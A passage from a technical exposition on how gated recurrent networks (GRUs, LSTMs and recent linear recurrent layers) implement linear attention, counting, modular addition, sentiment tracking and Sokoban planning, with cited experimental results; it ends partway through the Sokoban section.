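A second GRU layer can read the memory by multiplying it by the query. The first layer passes the query on through units with z = 1. In the second layer, each summing unit uses a query entry as z, and its candidate is its previous state plus a memory entry, so its state is the running sum of their products. Another unit with z = 1 copies the sum from the previous step. The readout subtracts this copy from the current sum to get the current step's product. With linear activations, two GRU layers run linear attention exactly. With sigmoid and tanh activations, the result is approximate, but for any fixed sequence length and bounded inputs, the error goes to zero as the signals shrink.

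### A GRU with a small update gate

If the update gate stays small, the GRU doesn't need to restore what it erases, and the reset gate is free to carry the query. Give the memory units no recurrent weights and set up two of them for each key-value entry:

```
update gates     z₊ = σ(b + κ k)          z₋ = σ(b − κ k)
candidate        h̃ = tanh(δ v)            for both
```

The bias b is strongly negative, so both gates stay near a small number ε = σ(b). The factors κ and δ are small too. At each step, the difference between the two units gains about 2εκδ·kv, and the update gates erase a fraction ε, approximately, of what the units already hold. Over T steps, the amount erased is at most about εT times the amount written.

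Suppose the key and value are both 1 at each of 32 steps, the sequence length in the imitation experiment. The sum should be 32. For small κ, the difference between the units, after rescaling, is 32·(1 − ε)³¹:

| Update gate ε | Recovered sum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 23.4 | 27% |
| 0.001 | 31.0 | 3.1% |
| 0.0001 | 31.9 | 0.3% |

The reset gate supplies the second multiplication because it multiplies the old state before the candidate is computed. An output unit with z = 1 can therefore compute products of the query and the stored values. The gates add an unwanted constant of 1/2, as in the LSTM, so this version also needs four memory units for each entry.

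A small example with actual sigmoids and tanhs confirms the derivation. Given the key-value pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), linear attention stores 2 + 8 = 10 and returns 30 for the query 3. The GRU with ε = 0.001, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 returns 29.9 after rescaling.

This GRU multiplies the query by the state from before the current step, so it leaves out the current token's key-value. That makes no difference in the regression task, where the question has a value of 0. In the imitation task it would cause an error, which the two-layer version avoids.

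Zucchet and colleagues mention another workaround in a footnote. If the GRU had no tanh, each new candidate could be far larger than the old state, and the next layer could correct for the exponential growth. The two constructions above keep the tanh and shrink the signals instead.

The LSTM version still has an advantage because its cell state adds up the key-values without distortion, and only the readout passes through a tanh. In the GRU, the memory itself passes through a leak or a tanh at every step, so errors build up over time. But both designs need small signals, cancelled constants and a limit on the sequence length, so these conditions are not a reason to rule out only the GRU.

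Jiang and colleagues' Mamba layer has the same kind of leak, which roughly halves the weight of the oldest example by the end of a prompt. Even so, they proved that the trained layer's loss on regression with d input numbers and N examples is at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N), which falls towards zero as N grows. Because they set the leak by hand, the result doesn't show that a GRU would learn a suitable update gate.

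### What training finds

Zucchet and colleagues trained several designs to imitate a linear attention layer with six input numbers. Each network had a linear embedding, one or two recurrent layers and a linear readout, without the normalization or skip connections common in modern networks.

The LSTMs imitated attention about as poorly as the GRUs, although according to the theory only the LSTM could implement it. The analysis above makes this less surprising, because both designs can approximate linear attention but only with unusual weights. In the small GRU example, the readout has to multiply its input by about 10 million. Zucchet and colleagues note that the LSTM construction needs a very specific configuration, so training may be unlikely to move towards it.

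Adding multiplicative input gating to the LRU greatly improved its imitation of attention. Replacing the gates with an ordinary one-hidden-layer network with the same number of parameters made the imitation much worse. The form of the recurrence mattered less than the multiplications, as gated linear networks did about equally well whether each neuron kept only its own state or all neurons fed into each other.

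The ranking was different for in-context regression, where the GRU did best. With enough parameters, the nonlinear networks beat the best single step of gradient descent. They can do this because sigmoids and tanhs let them compute functions beyond the sums and products available to a linear attention layer. Zucchet and colleagues infer that these networks use a more sophisticated method, but they did not recover it from the weights.

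Among the LRU variants, those that imitated attention better also did better at regression, but this relationship did not hold between different families of designs. An analyst who finds that a GRU solves a task well therefore still doesn't know whether it uses anything like attention.

### One gate or two in recent linear layers

The GRU's update gate controls both erasing and writing, and recent linear recurrent layers again raise the question of whether one gate should do both. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) calls this coupling "complementary gating" and compares designs with and without it. The networks read sequences from an artificial grammar in which one visible symbol can stand for several hidden states, and had to identify the right state from context. Harder versions of the task inserted random noise or rule-breaking symbols between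 the real symbols.

These accuracies are for the largest models, which have 67 to 90 million parameters. Gated linear attention (GLA) adds an input-dependent decay to linear attention but has no matching control over writing to the state.

| Model | Coupled gates | State size | No gaps | Noise | Rule-breaking symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | no | 52,000 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| DeltaNet | yes | 105,000 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
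| Mamba | yes | 166,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 210,000 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 332,000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Transformer | – | grows with length | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute much of Mamba and Mamba-2's lead over GLA to coupled gates. DeltaNet is an exception, which they explain by its inability to clear its memory quickly. But GLA also had the smallest state, less than a sixth the size of Mamba-2's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates.

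They also trained models on noise gaps of up to ten items and tested them on gaps of up to 100. Gated DeltaNet and a related model that needs more compute generalized best, while the Transformer's accuracy fell almost to chance.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues kept the state size fixed. Their Gated DeltaNet-2 extends Kimi Delta Attention, a version of Gated DeltaNet in which each key entry has its own decay factor. The layer has a decay vector α, an erase gate b and a write gate w:

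```
M̄  = M · Diag(α)
M′ = M̄ + (w ⊙ v − M̄ (b ⊙ k)) kᵀ
```

Kimi Delta Attention is the special case where every entry of b and w equals β, so this single number controls both erasing and writing.

With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 had a perplexity of 15.90 on Wikipedia text, against 16.81 for Kimi Delta Attention and 16.40 for Gated DeltaNet. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. On a test of retrieving one of several labelled items hidden in 4,000 tokens of text, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 37.8% and the other two about 28%. But on a test with a single, harder item at the same length, it scored 31.8% and Gated DeltaNet 60.6%.

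Controlling each entry separately helped more in the erase gate than in the write gate. On the test with several items, accuracy fell to 30.6% when all entries of the erase gate had to share one value, and to 35.2% when all entries of the write gate did. Both variants kept separate gates for erasing and writing, so these runs don't measure the benefit of separating the gates.

Another control added new key-values without the delta rule's correction, as linear attention does. It predicted text almost as well, with a perplexity of 16.28, but scored only 30.9% on the test with several items.

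At a smaller scale, the separate gates did not help. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) trained models with 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, using two optimizers, each with and without attention layers in the stack. In all four combinations, Gated DeltaNet-2 had the highest validation loss of the four delta-rule designs and Kimi Delta Attention had the lowest. In the best combination, their losses were 2.345 and 2.273, respectively.

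Each result comes from a single run, but this difference is seven times the roughly 0.01 below which Cerruti and colleagues distrust differences. The training recipe is a more serious concern, because they also found that the best learning rate depends on the design and the optimizer. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained all their models with one recipe, so either study may have favored the design that suited its recipe.

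Separate gates also add parameters. In Gated DeltaNet-2, the weight matrices for the erase and write gates make up a sixth of each layer's parameters. Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer (2026) found in *Muir* that the state update is far less sensitive to the erase gate than to the write gate. After the activation function and normalization, most of a key's magnitude is in a few entries, so most of the erase gate's entries have little effect on the update.

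They therefore gave the erase gate a matrix of much lower rank, changed how the layer reads its memory, and spent the saved parameters on a wider feed-forward network. Their models, with 166 million to 1.34 billion parameters, had 1.8–2.0% lower perplexity than Gated DeltaNet-2. This is consistent with the finding that the erase gate contributed most, since a gate can be important and still need few parameters. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) separates erasing and writing further by letting the layer erase under a different key from the one it writes to.

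Gates may also get credit for something else in the layer. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, compared small networks with 1,024 state numbers each and changed one component at a time. The networks had to recall values from a list of 32 key-value pairs. These are average accuracies over 10 or 20 training runs:

| Component | Tested in | Without | With |
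|---|---|---|---|
| Short convolution | Gated DeltaNet | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Short convolution | Mamba-2 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Erasing under the current key | RWKV-7, no convolution | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Erasing under the current key | RWKV-7, with convolution | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Decay | DeltaNet, no convolution | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Linear attention takes the key and value from the same input, so when a value arrives one token after its key, the layer must combine them first. The convolution does this by mixing each token with the three before it. It adds nothing to the recurrent state, yet it mattered more than either form of erasing. Its benefit depended on tuning. With a better learning rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 0.87 without the convolution and 0.999 with it.

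Over 20 runs, accuracy with and without decay differed by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The first three runs were misleading, since decay had appeared to lower accuracy by 0.32.

Boesch and Wee also found a failure that came from training, although it looked like a limit of the architecture. They put a series of distractors between four key-value pairs and the question. Every recurrent design scored at chance, about 0.02, while an attention network scored 1.0. When they varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, a two-layer Gated DeltaNet that read the sequence in both directions scored above 0.8 in seven of ten runs, and several runs were perfect. With the distance fixed, only one run in ten succeeded, even with more questions per sequence.

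## What trained LSTMs and GRUs do on counting, modular addition and sentiment

The gates of an LSTM or a GRU can change at every step, but trained networks often behave more simply. The gates may stay at their limits and act like switches, or they may vary so little that constants can replace them. Even when the gates vary more, the network may be almost linear near the states it visits. Counting, modular addition and sentiment classification provide an example of each.

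### How an LSTM cell counts

The usual test of counting is the language aⁿbⁿ, which contains every string of a's followed by equally many b's. A network that reads aaabbb one symbol at a time has to store the number of a's in its state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that a single LSTM cell can do this. With large weights, a sigmoid returns almost exactly 0 or 1, and a tanh almost exactly −1 or 1. The cell update c′ = f·c + i·c̃ then reduces to four operations:

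| Operation | Forget gate f | Input gate i | Candidate c̃ | New cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count up | 1 | 1 | 1 | c + 1 |
| Count down | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Ignore the input | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

For aⁿbⁿ, both gates need a large positive bias, and the candidate needs a large positive weight for a and a large negative one for b. The cell then ends at 0 if there are as many a's as b's. Other units must check that no a comes after a b. The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ needs two such cells, for example one that counts a's up and b's down and one that counts b's up and c's down. The network reads each cell through a tanh, which reliably shows whether a counter is at 0 but not whether two counters are equal, since tanh(5) and tanh(6) differ by less than 0.0001.

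In practice the gates fall slightly short of 1, so the counter leaks. After n a's and n b's, a forget gate of f leaves an error of about n²(1 − f). With a forget-gate bias of 10, the error is 0.45 of a count at n = 100. But 1 − f shrinks exponentially as the bias grows, so a bias of 14.6 gives the same error at n = 1,000. Training can therefore reach a good counter without finely tuned weights.

### Why a GRU cannot count without limit

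A GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, so counting to 1,000 in equal steps requires steps of 0.002 or less. Each write also erases part of the old state, which makes equal steps hard to produce. If the gate is always 0.1 and the candidate always 1, a state that starts at 0 grows by 0.1 at the first step but by only 0.0135 at the twentieth.

Weiss and colleagues mention another method, dividing the state by a fixed number for each symbol. A unit that starts at 1 and halves for every a holds about one millionth after 20 a's. It cannot double for every b, so the network needs a second unit for the b's and has to compare two tiny numbers. Both methods require gates at exact intermediate values, whereas the LSTM's counter only needs them close to their limits.

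A real LSTM can't count indefinitely either, because a 32-bit floating-point number can count exactly in ones only up to about 16.8 million. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) makes the contrast between the LSTM and the GRU precise by letting all weights grow in proportion, so that every gate approaches 0 or 1. In that limit, a GRU unit can hold only −1, 0 or 1, however long the input is, so the GRU is equivalent to a finite-state machine. The LSTM is not, because its cell can hold any whole number from −n to n after n symbols.

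This limit does not apply to a GRU with small weights and a fixed maximum length, such as the one described earlier that approximates linear attention.

### What training produced

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with one layer of 10 units, to accept or reject strings. The training strings went up to n = 100 for aⁿbⁿ and n = 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Each test set had 1,000 strings, with n up to 200 for aⁿbⁿ and 150 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and the number of each letter could differ from n by up to two.

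| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 98.6% | 86.9% |
| Accepts strings with one b too many (aⁿbⁿ task) | above n = 256 | above n = 38 |
| Rejects correct aⁿbⁿ | above n = 256 | above n = 198 |
| Rejects correct aⁿbⁿcⁿ | above n = 120 | above n = 63 |

The accuracies understate the difference in performance. If each shift from −2 to 2 was equally likely, a network that rejected every string would score about 80% on the first test and 96% on the second, so the GRU did worse on aⁿbⁿcⁿ than it would have by rejecting every string.

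The value of one LSTM cell rose steadily during the a's and fell during the b's, and the network for aⁿbⁿcⁿ had two such cells. No GRU unit had such a clear role. A few seemed to count within a limited range, but on a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's they became erratic around step 1,750.

The LSTM failed at long lengths because its steps up and down were slightly unequal. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for each *a* and subtracts 0.98 for each *b*. If the readout tolerates half a count, a failure at n = 256 means the steps differed by only about 0.2%. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) accordingly classes LSTM counts as graded quantities that drift with length rather than exact numbers.

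*Counting in Language with RNNs* (Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini, 2018) plotted the states of networks with two units. In the best LSTM, the cell moved down by about 0.4 for every a and back up by the same amount for every b. This is the counter in the table above, up to a change of sign and scale. The GRU's steps shrank as it read more a's, as expected.

That LSTM had peepholes, extra connections that let the gates read the cell state directly. After training on strings up to n = 10, two of 20 such LSTMs still worked beyond n = 100,000. The best ordinary LSTM reached only n = 32, and the best GRU reached 40. Fun and colleagues also gave a GRU separate gates for keeping and writing, which should have removed the obstacle, but the modified GRU did no better. This is possibly because its count feeds back into all its gates and can disturb them as it grows, whereas an LSTM passes the count through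 a tanh first.

Merrill found that GRUs can count well past their training lengths if they learn to predict the next symbol instead of classifying whole strings. A GRU with two units, trained on aⁿbⁿc with n up to 1,000, predicted 99.9% of symbols correctly for n between 2,000 and 2,200, the same as an LSTM. But the GRU's method was much more fragile. When Merrill added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at every step, the LSTM stayed at 99.9% while the GRU fell to 53.9%, roughly the score of a network that predicts c after every b. A GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, so counting to 2,000 requires steps of about 0.001, and the noise was about 100 times as large.

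### Counting in recent linear layers

Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, applied the argument about coupled gates to current designs. They compared Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet with xLSTM, a successor of the LSTM that some of them helped develop. One type of xLSTM layer adds key-value products to a matrix, as linear attention does, but has separate input and forget gates. The other type is a nonlinear recurrent layer whose gates depend on the previous state.

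They trained two-layer models on sequences of length 128 and tested them at length 2,048. Besides the two counting languages, the tasks included naming the most frequent symbol (majority) and deciding whether the number of 1s is odd (parity). These are the best accuracies from five runs:

| Model | aⁿbⁿ | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, matrix layers only | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
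| xLSTM, both types of layer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative factors allowed | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Hartl and colleagues had expected Mamba-2 to count badly because one quantity sets both its forget gate f and its input gate i, as in a GRU. But their equations link the gates less tightly than a GRU does, where f and i add up to 1. In Mamba-2, f = e^(−a·i), where a is a learned non-negative number. If a is close to 0, the layer keeps nearly all of its existing state however much it writes, and the state has no upper limit. Mamba-2 can therefore represent a good counter, so its low scores must come from the weights it learned.

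The comparison with a GRU fits Gated DeltaNet better. Apart from the decay, writing a value v under a key that already holds m gives (1 − β)m + βv, which is the GRU's weighted average. But the version with negative factors scored highest on aⁿbⁿ, so gate coupling does not predict the whole ranking. Hartl and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether any of these models contains a counter like the LSTM's.

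Parity requires counting modulo 2, and keeping a growing total makes this harder. A state that changes sign at every 1 is enough to track parity, but the network must be able to multiply that state by −1, which explains why negative factors helped Gated DeltaNet. The xLSTM with nonlinear layers can switch between two states and solved parity at every length.

### An LSTM that adds modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2024, researchers analyzed an LSTM with 113 units that had learned this task. It read two numbers, a and b, one after the other, then scored each of the 113 possible answers. Unlike a standard LSTM, it used a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, in place of the tanh and output gate that turn the cell state into the hidden state, and its readout applied two matrices in sequence instead of one.

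The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and weight decay was very strong. The network first memorized the training pairs and only much later, quite suddenly, began to answer the others correctly. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

The analysts then tried to do without the gates. They replaced the forget gate by its average and the input gate by 1, and removed the tanh from the candidate. None of these changes lowered accuracy. They also left out the first of the network's two ReLUs at no cost. Without varying gates, the two numbers affect the hidden units separately, so what the LSTM does fits in two lines:

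```
hidden units   r = ReLU(u[a] + v[b])
scores         W r
```

Here u and v are lookup tables with one row for each number, and W is the product of the two readout matrices. The tables are almost identical, as one might expect because a + b = b + a, and using one table for both numbers did not reduce accuracy. This leaves about 25,500 of the original 129,000 weights. Together, the replacements made the model about 5% less accurate than the original LSTM.

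When the analysts trained the simplified model from scratch, it also grokked, but only if the readout again consisted of two matrices. They did not establish why. Weight decay on a product of matrices favors low rank, which may have helped the network find a regular solution.

Each hidden unit's column in the table is a wave. As a goes from 0 to 112, the column's entries rise and fall with a single frequency, around a constant. The columns of W are also waves with one dominant frequency each. Waves are useful here because of the 113th roots of unity, which are 113 evenly spaced points on a circle that add up to zero. Suppose s is the right answer and the score for an answer s′ is

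```
Σ cos(2πf(s′ − s)/113)    over all frequencies f from 0 to 112
```

For s′ = s, every term is 1 and the sum is 113. For any other answer, the terms cancel to exactly 0. If the frequencies are weighted unevenly, the terms cancel only approximately, but the sum is still clearly largest for the right answer.

According to the analysts, the network's scores contain one sum of this kind that peaks at s and another that peaks at −s. To tell these apart, the network has to learn 113 constants, one for each answer, and grokking happens once it has learned them. As evidence, they report that the network was more likely to get an answer wrong if no training pair had that answer.

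This explanation cannot be complete, because the derivation leaves out the remaining ReLU. Without it, the score for each answer is a number that depends on a plus a number that depends on b, and scores of this form cannot solve the task. Suppose we add up the score of the right answer over all 12,769 pairs, and then do the same for the answer that is one too high. In both sums, each value of a occurs exactly once with each answer, and so does each value of b, so the two totals are equal. But if the network were always right, the first total would be larger. A learned constant for each answer does not change this, because it adds the same amount to both totals.

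The ReLU can supply what is missing. Take a hidden unit with the wave cos(ωa) and no constant:

```
cos(ωa) + cos(ωb)  =  2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2)
ReLU(x)            =  x/2 + |x|/2
|cos θ|            =  2/π + (4/3π) cos 2θ − …
```

With θ = ω(a + b)/2, the last line contains the term cos(ω(a + b)), a wave that depends on the sum of the two numbers. Its strength varies with a − b but is never negative. The readout can combine such waves from many units into the sum over frequencies given above. The published analysis of the LSTM did not include a search for this term.

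*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found the same gap in well-known earlier work on a small Transformer, which explained most of the network but treated its ReLU layer as a black box. Later work strengthens other parts of the account. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found an algorithm based on waves in a recurrent network trained on modular addition, and confirmed by changing the weights that high accuracy depended on the frequencies of those waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) showed that the neurons in a network with one hidden layer together cover the required frequencies, and that the random initial weights determine each neuron's final frequency.

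The analysis is therefore convincing about the LSTM's structure, but it doesn't fully explain the algorithm. It also reveals little about how gates compute, because this network hardly used them. With only two inputs to combine, the LSTM had become an ordinary network with one hidden layer.

### Fixed points and the running total in sentiment

In sentiment classification, a network reads a review word by word and decides whether it is positive or negative. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used three collections of reviews to train an LSTM, a GRU, a plain recurrent network and a cell whose only gate is an update gate. They then looked for fixed points, which are states that the network's update leaves unchanged when the input is zero.

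The weights define the update h′ = F(h, x), so a computer can search for states where F(h, 0) is almost equal to h. The search started from states that the network had visited while reading reviews, and found about 500 approximate fixed points for each design. Near a fixed point h*, a linear formula approximates the network:

```
h′ − h*  ≈  J (h − h*) + B x
```

Each entry of J measures how much one unit's new value changes when another unit's old value changes slightly, and each entry of B measures how much it changes when an input changes slightly. The weights and the chosen fixed point determine both matrices.

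A single tanh unit with h′ = tanh(2h) illustrates the method. It has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. The slope at 0 is 2, so small deviations from 0 roughly double at each step. The slope at ±0.96 is 0.17, so small deviations there shrink quickly. The unit can therefore store one bit, and an analyst can work this out without running it on any data.

With many units, the eigenvalues of J replace the slope. Each step multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ, so near that fixed point λ acts as the retention factor does in a gated linear network. If |λ| < 1, the deviation shrinks to 37% of its initial size after 1/|ln |λ|| steps, which is about 1,000 words for λ = 0.999 and less than two words for λ = 0.5.

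In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the fixed points lay along a nearly straight curve aligned with the readout weights. Near each fixed point, almost all deviations vanished quickly, but the slowest lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while an average review has 175 words. The slowest to vanish was the deviation along the curve. Positive words pushed the state one way along the curve, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

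Such a line of resting states is called a line attractor. The network uses it to keep a running total of positive minus negative words, and the readout classifies the text by whether the total is above or below zero. All four designs had an approximate line attractor on nearly all the datasets.

The linear formula's error was about 10% for a single step, but errors accumulated over a review, and the linearized LSTM classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linearized LSTM did poorly because of errors in the approximation rather than because it kept a running total.

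### How gated networks handle "not"

The gated networks must do more than keep a running total, which ignores word order. On Yelp, the LSTM, the GRU and the one-gate cell reached 95.1–95.8% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for a simple model that adds up a weight for each word and 93.0% for the plain recurrent network. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, traced the difference to words such as "not" and "extremely", which change the meaning of the words after them.

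The first networks were trained on an artificial language in which one symbol reversed the values of the next four words and another doubled the value of the next word. These symbols pushed the network's state off the line attractor. While the state was off the line, words had a different effect on the total. The state returned to the line when the symbol's influence ended.

A GRU trained on Yelp reviews worked the same way. Two sideways directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where modifier words moved the state. Deviations in these directions faded with time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words on average, so the influence of "not" lasted for several words. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed both directions from the state at every step, the GRU lost its sensitivity to context but still added up positive and negative words. This result supports dividing the state into a running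 total and a temporary context.

The gates matter here because the effect of "bad" in "not bad" depends on how far the state has moved sideways, so the network must multiply the state by the current input. Three such products explained 98% of how the GRU's response to words changed after modifiers. They resemble side gating, except that the GRU stores the result. Adding decaying modifier effects of this kind to the simple word-counting model raised its accuracy from 93.6% to 95.6%, which closed about 90% of the gap to the GRU.

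Shuffling the words lowered the accuracy of all three gated designs by similar amounts. All three also made different predictions for "not awesome" and "not awful" than for "awesome" and "awful", while the plain network's predictions hardly changed. Most of the internal analysis was repeated for the LSTM, with similar results, but not for the one-gate cell. The removal experiment covered only the GRU.

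### When two designs share a mechanism

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues compared the same four designs on a larger scale in a second 2019 study, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: remembering three bits, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. The networks also varied in size, activation function, weight decay and random initial weights.

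One of the two comparisons measured how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks. By this measure of geometry, the networks clustered by design and activation function. A trained network could score as more similar to an untrained one than to a trained network with a different activation function.

The arrangement of fixed points, the other property compared, was far more uniform. On the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, with unstable ones between them that directed the state from one memory to another. For the noisy signals, all designs had approximate line attractors.

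However, the arrangement of the line attractors varied with the activation function, and the comparison on the memory task excluded the less than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points. To add up the signal, the plain network used one direction with an eigenvalue near 1, whereas the gated networks spread the total over many directions. Matching single units or eigenvectors between an LSTM and a GRU could therefore fail even though both keep the same running total.

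*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) presents the shared arrangement of fixed points as an established result, but fixed points do not always explain what a network does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), Torre, Viscione and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences that switch between hidden states. Each network settled at a single fixed point without input, but with noise its state moved around closed loops, pausing in some regions and jumping between others. Linearizing at the fixed point explained little of this motion. Torre and colleagues examined the connections instead and found that some neurons accumulated noise and a few others then triggered the jumps.

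A shared arrangement of fixed points is thus good evidence that two networks store the same kind of information, but weaker evidence that they update it in the same way. On sentiment, the evidence for a shared update is stronger for the LSTM and the GRU, since both keep a running total and temporarily leave the line of fixed points after "not". The one-gate cell also keeps a running total, but so far only its output after "not" has been shown to match theirs, not the mechanism behind it. On counting, the LSTM and the GRU can give the same outputs up to n = 2,200, even though the LSTM adds equal steps and the GRU squeezes the count into a fixed range. Adding noise reveals this difference.

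LSTMs and GRUs use the same mechanism for sentiment but not for counting, because counting requires more precision. Suppose a memory fades with a time constant of 1,000 steps, as in the LSTM trained on Yelp. At the end of a 175-word review, 84% of the first word's contribution remains, which is enough to decide whether the total is positive. On aⁿbⁿ with n = 100, the same leak would make the count wrong by nine. A GRU can therefore use the LSTM's mechanism when a rough total over a few hundred words is enough, but not when the total has to be exact at any length.

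## Reading a planning algorithm from the weights of a Sokoban-playing network

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for a planning algorithm in the weights of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. A plan consists of many moves that have to fit together, so storing one takes more than the single number needed for a running total. The network has 1.29 million parameters, ten times as many as the LSTM that adds modulo 113. It learned by trial and error, from rewards alone, without a simulator of the game or a built-in search procedure, so any planning it does must come from its trained weights.

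### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Each level is a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge and four boxes. The network earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. After two billion training steps, it solved 99.3% of the standard test levels, 76.6% of the medium ones and 42.8% of the hard ones.

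Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They found that such a network solves more levels if it sees the opening position several times before moving. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, six of these "thinking steps" raise the solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. This suggests that the network plans, but doesn't show how it does so.

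An encoder first turns the picture of the board into numbers. Three LSTM layers, each with 32 channels, then process them. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The layers are convolutional, so they compute each square's new number from the 3 by 3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The weights from one channel to another form a kernel. The three layers run three times per move, and each run is called a tick. A final ordinary network then chooses the move. This last network has about 0.8 million parameters, while the encoder and the recurrent layers together have fewer than half a million.

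The cell differs from the standard LSTM:

```
candidate      i  = tanh(W_ie ∗ e + W_i1 ∗ h_below + W_i2 ∗ h + b_i)
input gate     j  = σ(W_je ∗ e + W_j1 ∗ h_below + W_j2 ∗ h + b_j)
forget gate    f  = σ(W_fe ∗ e + W_f1 ∗ h_below + W_f2 ∗ h + b_f)
output gate    o  = tanh(W_oe ∗ e + W_o1 ∗ h_below + W_o2 ∗ h + b_o)
cell state     c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j
hidden state   h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′)
```

Here ∗ means convolution, e is the encoded board, h is the layer's previous hidden state, and h_below is the hidden state of the layer below. For the bottom layer, h_below is the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick. The equations omit two smaller inputs. One marks the edge of the board, and the other consists of averages and maxima over the whole board, which let information cross the board quickly.

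Here i stands for the candidate and j for the input gate. More importantly, the output gate uses a tanh, so it can be negative and reverse the sign of what it lets through. This adds a weight symmetry that the standard LSTM lacks. If all the weights and biases that produce a channel's i and o change sign, c′ and o both change sign, which leaves h′ unchanged. The sign of a gate therefore means little until the analyst multiplies it by the other factor.

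Taufeeque and colleagues tested which parts of the cell matter by replacing each with its average value at the first tick of every move. Replacing the forget gate lowered the solve rate by only 2.7%, and replacing the cell state lowered it by 21.3%. Doing the same to i, j, o or h left the network unable to solve any level. From one move to the next, the cell therefore behaves roughly like this, where μ is a constant:

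```
h′ ≈ o ⊙ tanh(μ + i ⊙ j)
```

The network keeps its plan mainly by feeding the hidden state back through the kernels. It makes little use of the protected memory that the LSTM was designed to provide. In the modular-addition LSTM, too, a constant could replace the forget gate.

### Multiplying the encoder layers together

The encoder has two convolutions with 4 by 4 kernels and no activation function between them. Its individual weights have no fixed meaning because training could mix the channels between the two convolutions in any invertible way and undo the mixing in the second, just as a gated linear network can mix its queries.

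Multiplying the layers together removes this ambiguity. In a one-dimensional example, suppose the first layer computes a[x] = p[x] + 2p[x+1] from the picture p, and the second computes 3a[x] + a[x+1]. Together they compute 3p[x] + 7p[x+1] + 2p[x+2], so a single kernel (3, 7, 2) replaces both. In the Sokoban network, the same calculation combines the two encoder layers with a gate's 3 by 3 kernel into one 9 by 9 kernel that maps the picture directly to the gate.

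These combined kernels are easy to read because each kind of object has its own color in the picture. The agent (the player's piece) is green, boxes are brown and targets are red. For example, a red patch two squares to the right of a kernel's center means the gate responds to a target two squares to the right.

### Where the network stores its plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had already found the plan in the activity of another network of the same design, which they trained themselves. They used linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. A probe that read only the network's state at that square did almost as well as one that read the surrounding patch, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. Adding the probe's direction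 vectors to the state made the agent push a box along the longer of two routes in 56% to 81% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with at most 32% for vectors from random probes.

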